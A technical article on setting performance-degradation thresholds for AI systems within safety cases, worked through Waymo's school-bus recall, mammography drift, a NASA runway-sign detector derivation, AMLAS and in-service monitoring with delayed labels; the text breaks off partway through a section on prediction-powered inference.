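# Performance-degradation thresholds for AI systems and their place in a safety case

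## What a degradation threshold is and what it has to do

A performance-degradation threshold is a number, fixed in advance, that marks how much worse an AI system may get in service before its operators have to act. It is used in safety engineering as part of a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case describes the system as it was when it was approved, but its performance may later decline, for example after the maker updates the software or a hospital buys new scanners. The people who set the threshold also decide beforehand what happens if the decline exceeds it.

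Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo ran into the problem in the autumn of 2025. Its cars were already operating without human drivers, and their software included a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. With that release, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out set off again too early, because the software had calculated that they were in the bus's way.

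Waymo's recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, gives 22 September as the date of the first known event, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In October, engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. An internal committee decided to send out a fix on 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, and all 3,067 cars had it by 17 November, 18 days later. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

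The fix had passed validation before it was released, but Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November 2026 into whether it had worked. NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete.

The most important detail in the chronology is how late the risk analysis came. The committee began to analyse how dangerous the behaviour was on the same day it decided to fix it. On 2 December, ten weeks after the first event, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo may have had an internal limit on how many illegal passes were too many, but none appears in the chronology. A degradation threshold is a limit of this kind, worked out before the first event.

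### Hazards, claims and the safety case

A hazard is a system state or event that can lead to harm. For example, a car moving past a school bus with its stop arm out is a hazard because it could hit a child. In a hazard analysis, engineers list a system's hazards, work out how each could come about, and estimate what harm could follow and how often. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and risk combines severity with likelihood. No useful system has zero risk, so somebody has to decide what level is acceptable, and more severe harms have to be rarer.

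A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument is made up of claims, which are statements that must be true for it to hold. The claims form a tree, with test results and other evidence at the bottom. For example, "the cars are acceptably safe in Austin" might rest on "the cars stay stopped for school buses", which might rest on "the cameras recognise a stop arm".

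Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument holds only while its stated context holds. For vehicles, much of that context is called the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. A safety case can therefore fail because the surroundings change, even if nothing in the system breaks.

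Regulators have started to rely on safety cases and in-service monitoring. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafts rely more on these than on pass/fail tests, according to a co-chair of the drafting group, whose explanation appears in session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). The draft rules also require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events on the road and use what they learn to update the list of hazards, according to *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley.

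### Why performance declines

An AI system's performance can degrade because its inputs change. De Vries and colleagues, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial breast-screening AI on three years of stored X-ray images from a UK screening programme to see how many women it would have recalled for more tests. During that time, technicians updated the software on four of the five X-ray machines, but the AI stayed the same. Its monthly recall rate would have been between 8.3% and 13.2% on images from before the update and between 23.8% and 38.6% on images from after it. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed under 8% throughout. The AI was not in live use, so no patients were harmed, but a clinic relying on it would have seen its recalls roughly triple after what looked like routine maintenance.

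In other cases the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. For example, doctors might revise the criteria for diabetes, so that a blood result that counted as healthy last year counts as diabetic now. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift, using *X* for the inputs and *y* for the right answer. Covariate drift is a change in *P*(*X*), the distribution of inputs, as in the mammography case. Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y*|*X*), the probability of each answer given the same inputs, as when the diagnostic criteria change. Target drift is a change in *P*(*y*), the overall probability of each answer, as when a pandemic makes pneumonia far more common.

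The system itself, or the way people use it, can also change. Waymo's August release is an obvious example. For a less obvious one, Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All four had met their acceptance criteria, and all four got worse even though nobody altered the models or their decision thresholds. The decline was associated with changes in hospital routine, such as vital signs that staff had not yet entered when the model ran, or laboratory results that were still pending. It was only weakly and inconsistently associated with changes in patient demographics. These associations come from one organisation and don't prove cause, but they suggest that an operator who monitors only the patients will miss the more likely cause of the decline.

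Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a drop in performance does not reveal which of these caused it. The remedies differ, and retraining on fresh data does little to fix a faulty release. Decline is also not certain. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues, who found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, but warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

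### The parts of a threshold

A robotaxi fleet might have the rule "If the cars illegally pass more than 8 stopped school buses for every 10,000 they meet, they come off the road." The metric is illegal passes, the value is 8, the exposure (the amount of use over which the operator counts) is 10,000 stopped buses, and the response is to take the cars off the road. The rule lacks a link to a claim in the safety case, such as "the cars are no more dangerous to schoolchildren than a careful driver".

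The choice of metric determines which kinds of degradation a threshold can detect. Two common metrics in medicine are AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks sicker patients above healthier ones, and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as the real ones and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. In Kopanitsa's System A, which predicts whether a patient is about to deteriorate, AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. A hospital monitoring only AUROC would have missed that the predicted risks were becoming less reliable.

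A metric needs a threshold before anyone can use it to judge whether performance is acceptable. Whether a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is good enough depends on what the other sensors catch, and it is better to settle that question before the miss rate reaches 2%. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore calls for developers to set clinically relevant thresholds in advance.

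A degradation threshold has to account for exposure, which people often forget. A count of twelve citations across 3,067 cars means little without the number of stopped school buses those cars met. Twelve citations in a hundred thousand encounters is a far lower rate than twelve in two hundred.

A degradation threshold needs to be tied to a claim and a planned response. Otherwise an operator can see that a metric has crossed the threshold without knowing what is no longer true or what to do about it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a response was ready. Google's screening AI had found more cancers than the first human reader on past mammograms from 115,973 women. The team then ran it at 12 London sites, with no effect on care, and had planned from the start to compare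 its recall rate with a target. After about two weeks the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team adjusted the cut-off, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still about twice the human one, which shows that a planned response may not be enough.

### Which numbers count as safety indicators

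UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls such a metric a safety performance indicator (SPI). According to the wording quoted in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024), an SPI is backed by real measurements and "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". This means the claim is false if the measured value is on the wrong side of the threshold. As Ratiu and colleagues note, a claim can also be false when the value is on the right side, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail.

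The engineer Philip Koopman uses this definition to distinguish SPIs from key performance indicators, which measure how good a product is. His example is how smoothly a self-driving car takes corners. Passengers care about this and the company should track it, but it may have little or nothing to do with crashes. The two might correlate, since poor control could cause both rough cornering and crashes. Even so, smoothness remains an ordinary performance indicator until someone gives it a threshold and ties it to a claim.

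Safety indicators can also be either lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions or injuries. A leading indicator counts events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses, broken traffic rules or a backup system taking over too often. Suppose a car has two redundant computers and one of them crashes every ten minutes. The passengers notice nothing, because the other takes over. If the safety case assumed one crash a year, both computers will fail together much sooner than calculated, and only a count of the individual computers' crashes gives warning of this.

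The school-bus case shows why the distinction matters. Waymo's collision count for this behaviour, a lagging indicator, stayed at zero while the count of illegal passes rose. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. However, the link between leading indicators and later harm is an assumption, and Ratiu and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee it in advance.

### A ladder of thresholds

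A single number rarely suffices, because the right reaction to a slight decline differs from the right reaction to a bad one. The outermost number is the performance limit, the worst performance at which the safety claim that depends on it still holds. It comes out of the hazard analysis. The operator then places up to three thresholds on the safe side of it. With invented figures for the school-bus hazard, the ladder could look like this:

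| Level | Illegal passes per 10,000 stopped school buses met | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service | about 2 | Nothing |
| Alert threshold | 4 | People must investigate |
| Restriction threshold | 6 | Degraded operation: no driving near schools at drop-off and pick-up times |
| Withdrawal threshold | 8 | The cars leave service |
| Performance limit | 10 | Above this, the claim is false |

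Degraded operation means staying in service with fewer functions, at lower speed, for fewer users or under more restricted conditions. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe a range from driving more slowly, to keeping them out of part of the map, to grounding the fleet.

The operator needs to start withdrawing the cars before the reported rate reaches 10, because the true rate can keep rising while the data comes in and the cars leave the road. Suppose the true rate rises by 0.5 a week, the figures reach the safety team two weeks late, and clearing the roads takes another week. When the reported rate is 8, the true rate is already 9, and it will be 9.5 by the time the last car parks. If the operator waited for a reported rate of 10, the true rate would reach 11.5, well past the point where the claim failed. The two weeks are the detection delay, the time between a real degradation and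 the alarm. The extra week is the response time, which runs from the alarm until the risk has come down. The lower thresholds also allow time to act. At this pace, investigators have four weeks between the alert threshold and the restriction threshold.

All of this assumes that performance declines gradually. A bad software release can raise the rate from 2 to 12 overnight, crossing every threshold at once, so the spacing between thresholds doesn't help. The damage then depends on how quickly someone notices and how many cars got the release on the first day.

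### One trip and the whole fleet

Some monitoring happens within a single trip or task. A car checks its own sensors many times a second and pulls over if one fails. Fleet monitoring adds up events from every vehicle over weeks or months. When the fleet breaches a threshold, there may be nothing for any individual car to do. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, one car's incident may be within the allowed rate, and only the record of the whole fleet can show whether there have been too many.

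An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows the difference between a safeguard within a single trip and a fleet metric. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigators, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The safeguard was used, but it gave the wrong answer. Nobody could have told from that trip alone whether the mistake was isolated or part of a pattern. The pattern was visible in the reports of such incidents that Austin's school district had been making since the start of the school year. A fleet metric also has to cover the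 human assistants, because they are part of the system that the safety case describes.

### What makes the number hard to choose

A useful threshold has to follow from the hazard, rest on something the operator can measure in service, and leave time to act. These requirements conflict. The most direct measure of the school-bus hazard is the number of children struck, but a threshold on that number would be crossed only after the harm it was supposed to prevent. The quickest signals are harder to relate to the hazard. Kopanitsa's hospitals could detect missing inputs as soon as a model ran, but estimating the number of missed sepsis cases from the share of missing blood results requires a long chain of assumptions.

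Many metrics fall somewhere in between, close enough to the harm to be informative but slow to become available. Kopanitsa found that confirming a sepsis case took 3 to 14 days and confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took 2 to 8 weeks. In breast screening, Kelly and colleagues could tell within about two weeks that their AI was recalling too many women, but they needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that it and the human readers had missed in the earlier test.

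## Deriving the performance limit from the hazard analysis

The limit of 10 illegal passes per 10,000 school buses was invented. To derive a real limit, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent, decide how often they can accept it, and work out how badly the AI component can perform before the harm exceeds that frequency. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) of NASA's Ames Research Center does the whole calculation for a neural network that reads airport signs. Pai makes strong simplifying assumptions but states them openly, so readers can check which ones the final number depends on.

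### From the hazard to a failure budget

The network is part of an emergency braking system for aircraft. While an aircraft taxis, a forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and the network checks the footage for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. When it detects one, the system warns the pilots. The hazard in the example is a missing warning, because distracted pilots could then enter a one-way taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road that crosses their path.

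How often this failure is acceptable depends on how bad the result would be. Aviation engineers give each failure a quantitative safety objective, which is its highest acceptable average probability, and regulators' guidance links that figure to severity. The missing warning counts as minor because the pilots are already watching for the signs and the system only adds a second layer of protection. The objective for a minor failure is one failure per thousand flight hours (10⁻³ per flight hour). The limit also depends on how people use the system. If pilots came to rely on the warnings and stopped looking for the signs, the same failure would be more severe and the objective would have to be stricter.

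That objective covers the whole warning function. To divide it among the parts, engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram with the unwanted event at the top and the failures that could cause it below, joined by OR and AND gates. Under an OR gate, any one failure can cause the event, so the probabilities of rare failures roughly add up, and their sum must stay within the objective. Under an AND gate, the event occurs only if all the failures coincide. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each can be fairly large. A second, independent sign detector would put the network under an AND gate and relax its target. Pai's system has no such backup, so a failure of the network alone is enough to lose the warning.

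The network's share of the budget is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a figure Pai takes from an earlier analysis of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues. This is about a tenth of the total, since 10⁻³ per hour comes to 4 × 10⁻³ over the four-hour flight that the analysis assumes. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, and each is a separate chance to fail. Dividing the per-flight share by two gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

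### From the budget to a miss rate

The network processes twelve images of each sign in the time available for detection. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15 metres per second, and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds a pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, consecutive or not, so the system misses a sign only if the network misses it in at least seven.

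Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and suppose the misses are independent of each other. The number of misses, *M*, then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of failing to confirm the sign is

*P*(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed over *i* = 7, 8, …, 12.

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose the *i* missed images from the twelve (792 for seven misses). The product of the other two factors is the probability that the network misses the sign in those images and finds it in the rest.

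This probability equals the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124, which is the performance limit. If the network misses the sign in more than 12.4% of images, the claim that it fails on at most one sign in 5,000 is false.

Pai nevertheless requires a miss rate of at most 0.10. Test images give only an estimate of the true miss rate, and a network that scored exactly 0.124 in a test could easily have a true rate above that. At 0.10 the chance of failing to confirm is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the objective. The gap of 0.024 has to cover both error in the test and any decline in performance during service.

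The limit depends on the confirmation rule. If five detections were enough, the network could miss up to about 17% of images, but if seven were required, it could miss only about 8%. A looser rule allows a higher miss rate but makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai does not model false alarms and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

The permitted miss rate also depends on the choice of formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used the five-detection rule with a Poisson distribution instead of a binomial and obtained a permitted miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, a network with that miss rate would fail on about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the objective.

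### How many test images the margin needs

To find out how large a test has to be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. For a test with η independent samples and a tolerance ε,

Pr(|true miss rate − measured miss rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²).

If δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger error, the test needs

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

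Pai sets δ at 10⁻³ and ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.10 and 0.124. The numerator is then ln(2,000), or about 7.60, and the denominator is 2 × 0.012², or 0.000288, which gives a test size of 26,393 images. If a network has a measured miss rate of 0.10 on a test of that size, its true miss rate is at most 0.112, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that this bound is wrong.

The required number of test images grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so a narrow margin requires a much larger test. If Pai had required 0.112 instead of 0.10, the tolerance would have been 0.006 and the test would have needed over 105,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any distribution. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which reduces the number to about 6,800 for miss rates near 0.10.

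Both figures assume independent samples from a representative set of airports and conditions. Twelve images of one sign taken within about a second are nearly identical, so they are not independent. If each approach to a sign counts as one sample, the team needs 26,393 approaches, or over 13,000 flights at two signs per flight.

### What a decline does

The same formula gives the effect of a decline in service:

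| Miss rate per image | Chance of failing to confirm a sign | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/4 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 0.15 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.4 times |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 20 times |

When the miss rate *p* doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the chance of failing to confirm a sign grows 78-fold. The increase is this steep because a failure takes at least seven misses. The probability of seven independent misses is proportional to *p*⁷, which grows 128-fold when *p* doubles. The factor for the remaining images, (1 − *p*)⁵, reduces the increase somewhat. Near the limit, raising the miss rate by 10%, from 0.124 to 0.136, nearly doubles the risk.

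Because the risk rises steeply with the miss rate, engineers can be off by a factor of two in the fault tree without changing the limit much. For example, if the airline moved to airports where aircraft meet four No Entry signs per flight instead of two, the budget per sign would halve to 10⁻⁴, but the limit would only fall from 0.124 to 0.111. However, a small error in the measured miss rate makes a large difference to the risk. An operator would have to detect a rise of two or three misses per hundred images, and the longer that takes, the more flights run outside the objective.

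The limit applies to the long-run average, and a single approach gives little evidence of that average. Pai also derives a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of twelve images by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.10 will exceed that ratio, with three or more misses out of twelve, on about one approach in nine. An operator who treated each of those as a breach would investigate a network that was performing acceptably.

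### When fog spoils every image

The binomial formula assumes that the twelve images are independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. They come from the same camera and show the same scene, and the network has no memory and always gives the same output for the same input. If fog or low sun hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all twelve, the chance of failure equals the single-image miss rate *p*, which at 0.10 is 500 times the objective.

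In a less extreme and more realistic example, the network misses 10% of images on 99 approaches out of 100, but misses half on the hundredth because of fog. Its average miss rate is 0.104, well below the limit. But it fails to confirm the sign on 39% of foggy approaches, so the overall chance of failure is 3.9 × 10⁻³, about the same as for a network that misses 20% of images in all weather. The network would meet the objective only if fewer than about one approach in 2,600 were foggy.

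Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, measured how far detection rates in particular conditions can fall below the overall rate. They ran an object detector on a public collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found. The detector found 65% of people both overall and on clear days, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure is weak evidence, since 22 people may have appeared in just a few images, but the rainy-night figure comes from 375. Fog was so rare in the collection that it hardly affected the overall rate.

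Herd and colleagues' remedy is to keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, along with a measure of its uncertainty. Engineers can use these to see where to test more or restrict use. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions produce 1,024 combinations. Herd and colleagues admit that in a realistic operational design domain, many of these would contain very little data.

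Pai defends the binomial model by saying that it only sets the requirements, and that engineers have to verify all of them, including the original one of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, on realistic image sequences. This division is reasonable, but Pai also argues that the per-image requirement meets the objective "by construction", and the fog example shows that this holds only if the misses are independent. An operator who monitors only the average miss rate could see it stay below 0.124 while the system fails far too often. Counting the signs that the system fails to confirm avoids this problem, but to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴, an operator needs about 15,000 approaches without a single failure.

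### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers would object to calculating a failure probability for software at all. Aviation software standards deliberately avoid such probabilities. Unlike a bolt, which can break at random, a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input, so a software fault is a design error that is either present or absent. The standards instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would do more harm. Likewise, standard fault trees include only hardware failures.

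Pai replies that the randomness is in the inputs. A trained network that no longer learns is as deterministic as any other program, but the images reach it in an unpredictable order. Its failure probability is therefore the combined probability of all the inputs that it gets wrong:

*P*(failure) = Σ *P*(*x*), summed over every input *x* for which the network's answer is wrong.

A network that reads signs perfectly except in dense fog, where it always fails, has a failure probability equal to the share of images with dense fog. That share is close to zero at a desert airport and much higher on a foggy coast. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, and can change even if the software does not. This makes it well suited to a degradation threshold, because an operator needs to catch such changes. It also means that a failure probability measured before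 approval is valid only for the conditions in which it was measured. Pai accepts this and says the probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

The objection still partly holds where a failure is reproducible. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, point out that if a particular input always triggers a failure, the failure is certain to persist until someone fixes it. They argue that developers have to eliminate such failures, and that finding one during validation invalidates the earlier assumptions. A team that knew its network failed on every sign with a cracked corner could not excuse the failure because cracked signs are rare enough to fit the budget.

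Outside aviation, too, Burton and Herd (2023) report significant debate over whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for complex functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. Regulators may settle the narrower question in practice. According to Pai, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposes linking safety objectives to the performance metrics of machine-learning components but does not explain how to derive one from the other.

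### How AMLAS gets from hazards to requirements

Pai's derivation fits one small component. Many safety engineers use a more general procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), developed at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes its six stages. The first two produce the performance limit, and the other four cover data, training, verification and deployment.

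In stage 1, engineers take the safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis and decide how much of each the machine-learning component must meet. A backup sensor or a human checker reduces what the component has to achieve. The resulting requirements are not yet written in machine-learning terms. For example, an object detector might have to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing when the car is 50 metres away.

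In stage 2 of AMLAS, engineers translate the component's safety requirement into requirements a developer can measure on a model. There must be at least one performance requirement and one robustness requirement, which states the conditions across which the performance has to hold. The engineers then check the translation, either through expert review or by simulating a system whose component meets the requirements and checking whether the system stays safe. They also have to consider which errors matter more. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, but a plain accuracy figure counts the two errors equally.

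Paterson and colleagues apply the procedure to stop signs. They start with how many signs a careful and competent human driver would miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's decision rule determine how many frames per sign the detector has to get right, and the braking distance determines how early it has to do so. The resulting requirement is to detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Two other requirements limit false detections to 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres.

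At 30 frames a second, a 1% false detection rate would produce a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so a 1% limit only makes sense if the car waits for several detections before it brakes. Whether the limit is adequate depends on the whole system, and a later change to the decision rule could make the same detector unsafe.

The developers then combine the three requirements into one metric, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. It covers missed signs, false detections and position errors. A single score is convenient for training but risky for monitoring, because a fall in false detections could offset a rise in missed signs and leave the score unchanged. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that the combined figure guarantees the separate requirements, and an operator would do better to monitor those separately. The score must also stay at or above 0.90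 across ranges of rain, fog, glare and sign damage. In an illustrative plot, it falls below 0.90 once the simulated fog passes a certain density, which gives engineers a boundary for the operational design domain.

Paterson and colleagues do not show how they get from the human driver's misses to the 95%. Shahbeigi and colleagues, three of whom helped to write AMLAS, say that it gives only high-level guidance on this step. They try to provide the missing detail through the example of a car that keeps itself in the centre of a motorway lane. At the system level, they require the probability of the car leaving the safe area to be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive the perception requirement that the car's estimated sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

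The next step is to determine how accurate the lane detector must be in each frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, and calculate a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, citing other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests. This raises the tolerated error rate from 2.7% to 11.1%, an increase they justify only qualitatively. They may well be right, but the lower requirement depends on those safeguards. If a later update weakens one of them, the detector may need an accuracy closer to 0.973 even though its performance has not changed.

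### Other bases for a limit

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given. Pai could get this level from aviation guidance, but many fields have no table that links severity to a probability. Hawkins and colleagues list other sources, such as the performance of an existing system, safety standards, and the views of experts and users. Operators often choose among a human baseline, the system's own performance at approval, and a duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

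A human baseline is easy to explain to the public, but it requires data on how often people make the same mistake under the same conditions, and a decision about which people to count. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so "careful and competent" is a stricter standard. Hawkins and colleagues would base the acceptable error rates for a cancer-screening AI on those of human experts at the same task, and also consider how closely a clinician checks the AI's output.

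Often nobody reviews the data on human performance until something has gone wrong, as in Waymo's school-bus case. A baseline for overall harm can also hide a specific hazard, since a robotaxi fleet could crash less than human drivers and still illegally pass more stopped school buses. Human errors are spread across millions of drivers, whereas a bad software release can give every car in a fleet the same fault on the same day.

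A "no worse than at approval" rule needs much less. The operator keeps the approval results, measures the same metric in the same way, and allows a margin for chance. The rule doesn't require anyone to know how the metric relates to harm, so it can't show whether a decline matters. If the miss rate of Pai's network rose from 0.05 at approval to 0.06, the network would breach the rule, even though its chance of missing a sign would still be less than a hundredth of the objective. But a network approved with a miss rate of 0.12 could cross the performance limit after a decline too small to notice.

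The rule also allows performance to decline gradually if the baseline moves with each update. Suppose every release may be 5% worse than the one before. Starting from a miss rate of 0.10, the fifth release reaches 0.128 and breaks the safety claim, though each release passed its comparison with the previous one. The operator can prevent this by always comparing with the originally approved performance. Even then, that performance may no longer be good enough if exposure has grown, for example because aircraft now meet more signs per flight.

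British safety law instead requires those responsible to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They may stop when the cost and trouble of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To apply this test, an operator needs a list of possible improvements with the cost and risk reduction of each. For the runway system, these might include a second camera, a better network or a lower taxi speed.

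ALARP is a good way to decide whether to improve a system, but it does not by itself determine how much worse the system may get. Its result also changes with the available technology. If a network with a miss rate of 0.05 came on the market at the same price, it would miss a hundred times fewer signs, and an operator who kept the old network might fail the ALARP test even though that network had not degraded. ALARP works better as an addition to a limit from the hazard analysis, because it obliges operators to make cheap improvements even while the miss rate is below 0.124.

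### How far to trust the measured value

Whatever the basis of the limit, the operator has to compare it with a measured value, and that value is uncertain. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, treat this uncertainty as part of the safety argument. They use subjective logic, a form of probability that keeps a separate number for what nobody knows. Herd and Burton (2024) set out the basic formulas in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* For a test with *r* successes and *s* failures,

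belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and the uncertainty shrinks as the test grows. If the runway network finds the sign in 90 of 100 independent test images, the belief is 0.88, the disbelief 0.10 and the uncertainty 0.02. These numbers correspond to a probability distribution for the true miss rate, which gives a more than one-in-four chance that the true rate is above 0.124. With 900 detections in 1,000 images, the measured miss rate is the same, but that chance falls to about 1%. It therefore makes sense to compare the limit with a pessimistic estimate of the miss rate.

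Subjective logic can also account for doubts about the evidence itself. If engineers do not fully trust a test result, they reduce both the belief and the disbelief and add the difference to the uncertainty. An example in Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* starts with a measured recall (the share of objects that the model finds) of 98%. Measurement uncertainty lowers the conservative estimate to 96%, and evidence about the model's calibration lowers it to about 95%. The miss rate therefore rises from a measured 2% to a conservative estimate of about 5%.

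The method is better suited to judging whether a system meets a limit than to choosing the limit. Pai notes that Burton, Herd and Zacchi suggest it could also help set target values but do not explain how. The discounts also depend on how much engineers trust each piece of evidence, which is partly a matter of judgement.

Herd and Burton distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about the test data and about the task and environment. A larger test reduces only some of this uncertainty. If the runway team collected another 26,000 images at the same sunny airports, it would estimate the miss rate more precisely but learn nothing about what happens in fog.

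## Measuring performance in service when the right answers are late or missing

The limit of 0.124 for the runway network is a miss rate for images that contain a No Entry sign. Engineers can calculate this rate during testing because people have marked the signs in every image, but nobody marks them in service. When the network misses a sign, its log entry is the same as for the thousands of images that contain no sign. The operator therefore can't calculate the metric that the safety claim depends on.

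In some fields the right answers, which engineers call labels, arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives medical diagnosis and credit scoring as examples. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Until then, the operator needs a proxy metric that can be measured right away and should move together with the metric in the safety case. A threshold on the proxy tests the safety case's claim only to the extent that the two metrics do move together.

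### Late labels and small audits

The simplest solution is to store the system's answers and wait for the labels. This gives the same metric as at approval, but for a past period. If the rate of illegal school-bus passes rose by 0.5 a week, as in the earlier example, then after an eight-week wait, like that in some of Kopanitsa's outpatient clinics, the true rate would be 4 higher than the reported one.

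The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. If doctors confirm obvious sepsis in three days and doubtful cases in fourteen, last week's figures come mostly from the easy cases. The system's warnings can also change the outcomes used as labels. A patient who gets antibiotics because of a correct warning may never develop sepsis, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

The operator can get labels sooner by paying people to check a small random sample of recent cases. This audit gives an unbiased estimate with a margin of error, provided that the reviewers are right and the sample is random. For a miss rate near 10%, 100 labelled images give a margin of about ±6 percentage points. Telling 10% from Pai's limit of 12.4% requires a margin of ±2.4 points, which takes about 600 independent images.

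Audits work badly for rare failures. If the true rate rose to one missed sign in 500, ten times Pai's objective, an audit of 100 approaches would still find no missed sign about four times out of five.

### Adding automatic labels to human ones

Another AI model can label cases far more cheaply than people can. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, put the cost of expert review in healthcare, law and finance at several dollars per case, and that of an AI judge at cents. But AI judges make systematic mistakes, and collecting more labels from a biased judge makes the performance estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

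Their software library, GLIDE, uses a small number of human labels to correct the judge. In its basic form, the method calculates

estimate = (judge's average on the unreviewed cases) + (average of human label minus judge's label on the reviewed cases).

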